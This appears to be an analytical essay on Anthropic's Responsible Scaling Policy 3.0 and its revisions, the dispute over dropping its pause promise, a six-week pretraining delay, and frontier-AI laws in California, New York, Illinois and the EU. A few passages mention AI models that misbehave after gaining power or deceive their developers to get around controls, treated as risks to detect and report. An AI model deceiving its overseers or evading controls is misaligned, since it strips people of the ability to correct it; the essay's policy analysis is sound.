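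Tests probably leave more uncertainty about alignment than about weapons. A weapons trial can at least measure whether beginners succeed, but testers may have nothing to measure in a model that would misbehave only after gaining power. Chris Painter of METR feared that without thresholds that could halt development, danger would increase gradually and no single moment would raise alarm.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

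Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. It attributed the changes to ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no company could meet alone. It could have kept the promise to reach ASL-4 and defined that level loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
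|---|---|---|
| Protections that aren't ready in time | A promise to pause, with an exception for some actions by competitors | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for the future | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals |
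| Accounts of the danger | Reports on capabilities and on protections | Risk Reports every three to six months that judge the overall risk |
| Outside scrutiny | Some input from experts | Public review of Risk Reports in certain circumstances |

In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic describes what it thinks would keep catastrophic risks reliably low if all frontier developers did it. Each developer would have to make a strong argument that its models will not cause or enable a catastrophe, and ideally an outside body would judge whether the argument was good enough. This is close to Karnofsky's standard from the Playbook, but Anthropic now says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone.

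Anthropic did promise to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The Risk Reports also cover some models used only inside the company, and in them Anthropic must explain why it decided to go ahead with a model. The Roadmap's goals include keeping central records of all important AI development and searching them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. By 2 April, Anthropic had completed two of its goals, one of which was to launch several unconventional security projects, and had set more detailed ones.

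Anthropic made outside review of its Risk Reports compulsory only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and at first only if it had heavily redacted the report. Karnofsky admitted that the threshold should ideally have been lower, but said the company had little experience with such reviews and would have little recourse if its chosen reviewer was unreasonable. Suitable reviewers were also hard to find, since many of Anthropic's employees had friends in AI safety organizations and might donate to them. He hoped that a firm promise of later reviews would encourage reviewers to prepare, and the company started trial reviews immediately.

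Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the newest.

- Version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this is right.
- Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
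- Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a public Risk Report. It also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full version, from all those with regular clearance to at least 200.

None of them brought back the general promise to pause.

Two of the revisions also changed how Anthropic measures automated AI research. The company now mainly checks whether the rate of progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold, the threshold would not count as crossed under version 3.4, even though AI would be doing much of the work. Anthropic reasons that the trend may simply continue in such a case, whereas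 it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. It would also count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define, which limits how firm any commitment tied to it can be.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither situation seems likely to arise often. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. Karnofsky noted that a company knows little about its competitors' protections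 or internal models. He thought the practical effects of this part of the policy, good and bad, were "pretty low".

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Mowshowitz argued that people should separate whether Anthropic was right to change its policy from whether it broke a promise. Even a good reason to break a promise does not remove the consequences of having made it. He thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, which he thought was much better than quietly dropping them when a model was ready for release.

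His evidence came largely from Anthropic's staff. In an earlier dispute over whether the policy made clear when the company would stop, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had accused a critic of not reading it and quoted its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Other critics said the company had used this impression to recruit people worried about AI risk and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter laws.

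Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new version, conceded part of this. He said many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected poor judgment. He disputed some of the other charges and pointed out that the early text was full of ambiguities about what a commitment meant.

Anthropic's defenders can point to exceptions in older versions of its policy. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without similar protections. Mowshowitz replied that this was a promise not to be the first to cross a threshold without protections, and that the new policy lets Anthropic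 do so.

Karnofsky's earlier writing supports his statement that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. In October 2023, he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause the development of more capable AI under global regulation. He was much less certain about a partial pause, in which careful developers would stop while others continued, and he presented RSPs as a compromise with people who were less worried than he was. Habryka also acknowledged that Karnofsky had described the commitments as weaker than many Anthropic employees had.

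On the narrower question, Mowshowitz has the better case. Karnofsky's intentions may have been consistent, but he wasn't working at Anthropic when it made the promise, and outsiders could only go by what the company and its staff said. They couldn't tell from the right to revise the policy that its central promise would be dropped before it was ever used. Karnofsky himself wished the original had given less of an impression that Anthropic was committing to act alone.

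The change may still have been an improvement. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked it at first but became more positive after studying it. They saw three options for a company whose protections weren't ready. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise to pause but use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. An exception that depended on adding little risk would also have tempted the company to claim that its models added little.

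Williams and Freund worried that releasing a model despite unacceptable risk would now lead to a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report, where before it would have broken a promise and caused a public scandal. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They thought it could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the most capable models. And they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and ignore the new reports.

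The two sides disagree most about public anger. Karnofsky thought that people who treat every loosened commitment as a betrayal make companies afraid to correct mistakes. He wanted critics to ask whether each change was good. Mowshowitz answered that anger was what gave the commitments any value, since nobody could enforce them in any other way. Karnofsky relies on the same mechanism when he expects embarrassment to keep Anthropic on track with the Roadmap. If Anthropic can revise its goals whenever they become too burdensome and critics accept this, it has less to be embarrassed about.

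Critics also objected to how Anthropic described the political climate. Karnofsky wrote that he was sad about the lack of interest in strong regulation but had to take it as given. One reader replied that the company's leaders had helped cause that lack of interest by publicly dismissing a pause, and should instead tell the world that competition was forcing them to abandon good safety measures. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if Anthropic really believed only collective action could solve the problem, it should have been campaigning harder for it.

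### Six weeks in November

Amodei did become more outspoken. Seven months after version 3.0, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company had decided that it needed better alignment and weight security before it trained the next generation. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay.

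Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees had moved from work on more capable models to projects including alignment. Models already on sale were not affected. Amodei also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment.

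He considered six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged the delay by how much it would postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the group's median estimate as only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

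| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
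| 60-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |

A delay of two to three days in the danger itself is only about 5 to 7% of the six weeks that the large run waited. The share is small most likely because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Staff can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments during the wait, so the run starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Competitors also continue their work, and if effective compute grows fourfold a year, as Shulman assumes, a rival's increases by about 17% in six weeks.

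The 14-day wait would have a larger effect because it would apply to every new model, at a time when AI systems do much of the research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so its figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies always comply. Even so, an estimate of a few days would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred before the training delay approached the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing down.

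Even if the pause barely delays the next model, that model will be safer if Anthropic uses the time to find a flaw in its security or in how it trains models. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that the company was taking several costly steps besides the delay, including moving researchers to safety. If those moves last, they could matter more than the six weeks.

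Other observers thought it was far too little. Häggström had earlier compared the company to a driver going 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who proposes to slow to 50 when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The AI Futures Project wanted an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because it thought that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

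The delay gives some support to both sides of the dispute over version 3.0. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the old commitments would someday force Anthropic to pause, but they never did. Yet the company postponed a major training run under the looser policy, as Karnofsky would expect of a lab where influential people take safety seriously. Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. A six-week delay at one stage of training, while other research continued, only weakly fits that description.

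The decision also depended entirely on the company's leaders. Amodei attributed it to a new judgment about the standard the next model should meet, not to a threshold that outsiders could have checked. Outsiders had no promise to hold Anthropic to in November, and they will have none in January if the improvements take longer than planned. Competitors can't take reassurance from an unannounced standard either, because they can't know when Anthropic will apply it again and can't promise to apply it themselves.

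Amodei seems to have thought there was a limit to how long one company could wait on its own. In the same essay, he recommended a law that would make all frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, at least four times as long as Anthropic made itself wait. The law would also let a qualified agency lengthen the wait.

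## How were lab standards meant to become law, and how far have they?

In June 2023, Karnofsky described how a voluntary standard could become law. A few labs would comply with it first, and a small profession would emerge to write the rules, design the tests and audit the results. Karnofsky's impression was that governments prefer to copy what already works, so when one decided to regulate AI, it would hire from this profession and adopt its rules. The rules would then become harder to evade, for example because government-authorized auditors could have wide discretion to declare AI systems unsafe.

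In April 2024, the US government hired Paul Christiano, a member of this circle, as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body that tested models and wrote guidance but could not order a lab to do anything. Binding rules came instead from US states and the European Union. The governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on frontier AI between September 2025 and July 2026, and the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to go with its AI Act.

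### Karnofsky's case for waiting

In Cold Takes in February 2023, Karnofsky gave several reasons for being nervous about early government action. He thought governments were "stickier" than companies, because they find it much harder to get rid of rules that no longer make sense. He also distinguished a "caution" frame, in which a race to build powerful AI could leave everyone worse off, from a "competition" frame, in which what matters most is who gets there first. He was sympathetic to both, but he expected governments to lean far too heavily toward competition, so someone who persuaded a government that AI was important might speed up the race. He thought even a very influential person would find it harder to predict how a government would use their advice than how a company would.

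He first suggested that governments avoid premature action, including more research on making AI capable. He also wanted them to hire people who took the largest risks seriously, and to gather intelligence on AI in other countries. A government could then learn that a rival was about to deploy something dangerous, or that the rival was far behind and there was no reason to rush. He suggested that the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA, which together spend over $10 billion a year, could fund alignment research. He also wanted governments to remain able to monitor and regulate AI later.

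Because laws are hard to change, there is good reason to test rules first on companies that adopt them voluntarily. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after version 3.0, which no legislature could do. But the same flexibility let the company drop its promise to pause, and a law is useful partly because the companies it covers can't rewrite it.

### Twelve ideas for Washington

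Less than two months later, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published a much more ambitious list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023). He proposed that the government require a license to develop frontier models or assemble large clusters of advanced chips. Frontier models would also have to pass strict safety tests, some run by an independent auditor, and have especially strong protection against theft. None of these proposals depended on labs adopting a standard first.

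Other ideas on the list were:

- export controls on the most capable models
- security features on chips that could verify compliance or shut the chips down
- incident reporting, much of it confidential
- clearer liability for harm
- an exemption from antitrust law for cooperation on safety
- a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly, such as a power switch that isn't connected to any network

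The example given for the last idea was a data center in Strasbourg that burned down in a fire made worse by the lack of an off switch.

Muehlhauser based the list on a view of the risk much like Karnofsky's, so they disagreed mainly about timing. He thought the United States generally regulated too much, but made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey thought it had a reasonable chance of causing something as bad as human extinction. He also wrote the list because many people had asked him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. He stressed that these were his own opinions and not Open Philanthropy's, that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them might do harm. He disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares.

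Karnofsky's and Muehlhauser's positions overlap. Karnofsky wanted governments to keep their options open, and several of Muehlhauser's measures create options. A government that tracks chips or can switch off a cluster can decide later when to use that power. Muehlhauser thought it was more important to be able to slow AI down in the most dangerous period than to slow it down in 2023. Licensing is different because officials would need criteria for granting a license from the first day, and nobody had good ones.

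The state laws include little of Muehlhauser's list. All three require incident reports, and Illinois will require independent audits, though not the kind he had in mind. None requires a license to build a frontier model. California's law creates no new liability for harm, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. It provides for a public computing cloud, CalCompute, if the state funds it. Muehlhauser had deliberately left a national research cloud off his list because he guessed that it would speed up AI and let more people train dangerously large models.

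### If-then commitments and a timetable

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, an introduction for policymakers published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024, describes more precisely what a law might copy. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are if necessary. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it.

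His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The capability, which he calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the notes he suggests this could mean that someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, would succeed more than 10% of the time. A developer whose model crossed the tripwire could deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer couldn't manage this, it should not even keep the model.

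The ideal test, giving novices the model to see whether they could build the weapon, is out of the question. Karnofsky suggested starting with a human expert, who would play a future AI model and advise novices over Slack while they worked on a harmless substitute. Testers could use the conversations to find where novices get stuck and turn those moments into quick questions for real models. A model that answered badly would probably be a poor adviser, but good answers would not prove that a model was a good one. Anthropic ran into this difficulty the following year.

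Karnofsky also gave an example timeline:

1. In the next one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish voluntary commitments, while those that already had them learned what was practical.
2. Starting in one to two years, there could be more emphasis on formal industry standards, outside audits and oversight.
3. Perhaps as soon as two years or so from then, policymakers could write regulations using commitments that had worked in practice.

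He thought 2024 was too early for officials to require specific commitments, though they could encourage companies to make their own. But he said voluntary rules would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that the law should eventually be stricter than what developers would choose for themselves. He also thought the approach would work poorly for dangers that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to notice the problem and react.

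California passed its law a year after he published this timetable, sooner than he had thought likely and before the formal standards and routine audits that were supposed to prepare for it.

### The slower route through standards bodies

Some researchers had tried to start with formal standards bodies. In 2022, Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke proposed additions to an AI risk management framework that NIST, the US government's standards institute, was drafting. They wanted developers to consider catastrophic outcomes when assessing risks, look for unintended uses of their systems, and report what they found. They also recommended a supplement for general-purpose models.

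NIST, a US government agency, published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eight months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy. The framework says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop until the risks can be managed. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't specify which test results would count as catastrophic risk.

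California's law gives documents like this an indirect role by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into their safety policies. Newman, one of the four researchers, praised the law in a personal capacity for "building on AI companies' voluntary commitments", according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

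Formal standards have a stronger legal position in Europe. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following an official European standard complies with the part of the law the standard covers. The European Commission asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. For general-purpose models, a code of practice serves in place of a European standard until one exists.

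Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, gives this code as an example of a law calling for new standards. He thinks it may be good for standards to evolve through a private body that stays close to the industry's daily practice, but complains that many technical standards are behind paywalls and hardly anyone reads them. Mueller (2026) goes further and argues that private standards govern AI better than traditional regulation because they draw on more expertise, adapt faster and work across borders. He concedes that they are voluntary and that industry may capture the process, but thinks good design and some government support can address both problems. The slow progress in Europe is a problem for his claim about speed, since a formal committee may need years to agree on one text, while companies can revise their own policies in weeks.

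### California put the labs' policies into law

The first American law came out of a failed California bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and made developers liable for some harms. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and convened a group of experts to suggest a workable alternative. One of the group's three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, where Karnofsky was working at the time. This connects the two efforts but doesn't show that Karnofsky influenced the group.

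Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025. After the experts reported in June, his office changed it to match their recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, two years and ten days after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy.

The drafters of California's SB 53 openly based its main requirement on what developers were already doing voluntarily. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. Senator Scott Wiener's office stated that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Karnofsky had predicted this, although the sponsors were three advocacy groups, Encode AI,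 Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, rather than former auditors who had joined the government.

The law covers developers of models that take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how they define dangerous capabilities, which protections they apply, how they secure unreleased model weights and how they use outside evaluators. The law does not set the capability thresholds or specify the protections.

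In several ways it goes further than the policies it copied:

- A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as can one that makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.
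- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.
- Employees responsible for safety get legal protection if they report a serious danger or a violation.

Karnofsky expected the threat of fraud cases and whistleblowers to discourage labs from gaming a voluntary standard. California made both threats more concrete. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and labs are not required to undergo audits that would provide evidence.

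A company can also loosen its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore be fined for breaking a promise, but can avoid the fine by withdrawing the promise first and explaining why. A developer with a demanding policy now takes more legal risk than one with a vague policy, which may discourage the kind of specific commitments that Karnofsky wanted labs to make.

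### New York moved toward California

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who co-wrote it, also presented it as a way to make labs keep their promises. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes him as saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".

The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, according to Tech Brew (2025). Venture capital firms and industry groups lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, connects the weaker duties in the final version to pressure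 from the technology industry.

Much of the new text in New York's RAISE Act came from California's law, which has no ban on releasing dangerous models. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

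New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in a few ways. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The power to write rules could matter more than the fines, because the office might be able to add requirements as tests improve, within the act's limits, whereas California's legislature would have to pass another law to set a minimum level of security. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

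### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois took the next step in Karnofsky's sequence when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its drafters took much of it from the California and New York laws, neither of which requires audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

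According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to send the report to the state and publish a redacted version. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

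TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could promise to do four things, do all four and pass its audit, and still release something risky. Dougherty (2026) quotes both of them in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

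Wisor's example suggests that TechNet exaggerated the auditor's power. If a framework says that outside experts will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, an auditor can check whether they did without deciding whether the model is safe. The auditor will still have to make subjective judgments if the framework promises something like "appropriate" protection, but the company chose that word. Under Karnofsky's plan, auditors would have had the discretion that TechNet feared, along with better standards to guide them.

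The law also reverses his order of events by creating demand for auditors before the profession is established. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have relevant experience, but at least one of them, METR, takes no money from AI companies, while Levi and colleagues describe an auditor hired by the developer. Companies similarly hired the credit rating agencies that rated their assets.

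OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI had told senators that it preferred federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". State lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, and California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could still override much of this state legislation.

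### Europe's code has a stopping rule

The European code of practice comes closest to Karnofsky's standard. Independent experts drafted it, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive versions. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signing the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

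Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety and security framework with levels of risk and criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search but can't find a qualified evaluator. These outsiders evaluate the model itself, whereas auditors in Illinois check the company's compliance.

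Copying is harder to prove here than in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international schemes, including the promises companies made in Seoul, and finds that they share the same core: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Drafters may have borrowed from the labs, but companies and officials working on the same problem could also have written similar documents independently. Gounardes and Bores, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, have since used Europe's rules to support their own bill, arguing in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that those rules proved it was feasible.

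| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from lab policies | Published safety framework | The same, largely through California's text | The same, through California and New York | Similar framework; direct copying is harder to show |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
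| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside checks | No required audit | No required audit | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models under the code, with exceptions |

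A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But the stopping rule in the European code has the same weakness as the American frameworks, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can question those criteria, so its staff will largely determine how strict the rule is.

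### Did the rules harden?

In February 2026, Karnofsky judged that the new laws required companies to have a safety policy, but not to adopt specific, ambitious protections or to pause. The American laws support his judgment. California's legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. New York's bill lost its most ambitious provision before it became law. Illinois passed its audit requirement after Karnofsky wrote, which adds a real obligation, but the auditor will measure each company against promises the company chose. Europe's stopping rule is a partial exception, because signatories have agreed not to proceed with a model if they consider its risks unacceptable.

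Karnofsky attributed the pattern to what officials would accept. In his experience of policy discussions, they cared enormously about whether a safety practice was feasible without unduly slowing the industry, so it was much easier to require what developers already did than what nobody did yet. In 2023, he had hoped that voluntary practices would become a floor for stricter rules if political support for reducing AI risk was strong, and that they might be the best available if support was weak.

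Karnofsky therefore now mainly wants companies to adopt more protections that don't slow them down, so that governments can later require them. Anthropic's filters against weapons questions would suit this approach, but a pause would not, because no company will pause for long just to test the idea for regulators. He still wants companies to describe the stricter rules they would support if the rules applied to all companies. If political support for strict rules appeared, he would favor something like drug regulation, in which developers have to make a case that the risks are low but can choose how to make it.

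### Do voluntary rules help or delay regulation?

On the favorable view, voluntary rules are a normal stage in making law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before officials turned them into regulations. Legislators can easily write bad rules for dangers nobody has experienced, and a practice that companies have already tried is less likely to backfire. Wildeford adds that such practices can acquire legal force without a new law. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a lab that skipped a common precaution would be easier to sue. The same comparison would presumably help a lab defend itself if it had done only what was common, even if the common practice was too weak.

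Opponents think voluntary promises can reassure the public while companies avoid anything costly. The commenter Ofer raised this possibility when Karnofsky first announced he would work on standards, and critics of Anthropic later said people had used its policy to argue against stricter laws. Wildeford shares some of the worry. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition. A reader of his article added that voluntary commitments could be worse than useless if they create a false sense of safety, because AI is moving too fast for the public to relax even briefly.

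The record doesn't support the strong version of this objection. Legislatures in California and New York passed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act after the leading labs had published their policies, so those policies did not stop lawmakers from backing stricter rules. California then took only two years to turn the idea into law. Broken promises can also strengthen the case for a bill. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argued that New York had to act because companies had failed to meet their voluntary commitments.

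A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. Twice, a legislature passed a bill with demanding provisions, and the final law was close to what the leading labs already did. Existing practice is an obvious compromise for a governor who wants one. The labs' policies may therefore have made it easier to pass some law and harder to pass a strict one. This effect is hard to separate from that of lobbying. Venture capital firms and AI companies were funding Leading the Future, a political group with $100 million, and without the labs' policies as a fallback, that pressure might have defeated the bills altogether.

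The labs that supported these laws had a competitive interest in them. According to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, Anthropic said that SB 53 would require standards it already followed, and that without the law, labs could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programs to compete. Karnofsky had counted on this self-interest in 2023. It makes careful labs useful allies in passing a law that requires what they already do, but gives them less reason to campaign for one that would stop them from releasing their best model. A law is also likely to require less of a lab the more closely it follows that lab's own policy.

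Speed is a problem for both sides. Wildeford notes that aviation had decades to turn good practice into law. The first compulsory audits of frontier labs are due in 2028, more than four years after Anthropic published its first policy. Illinois will not learn from them whether a model is safe to release.
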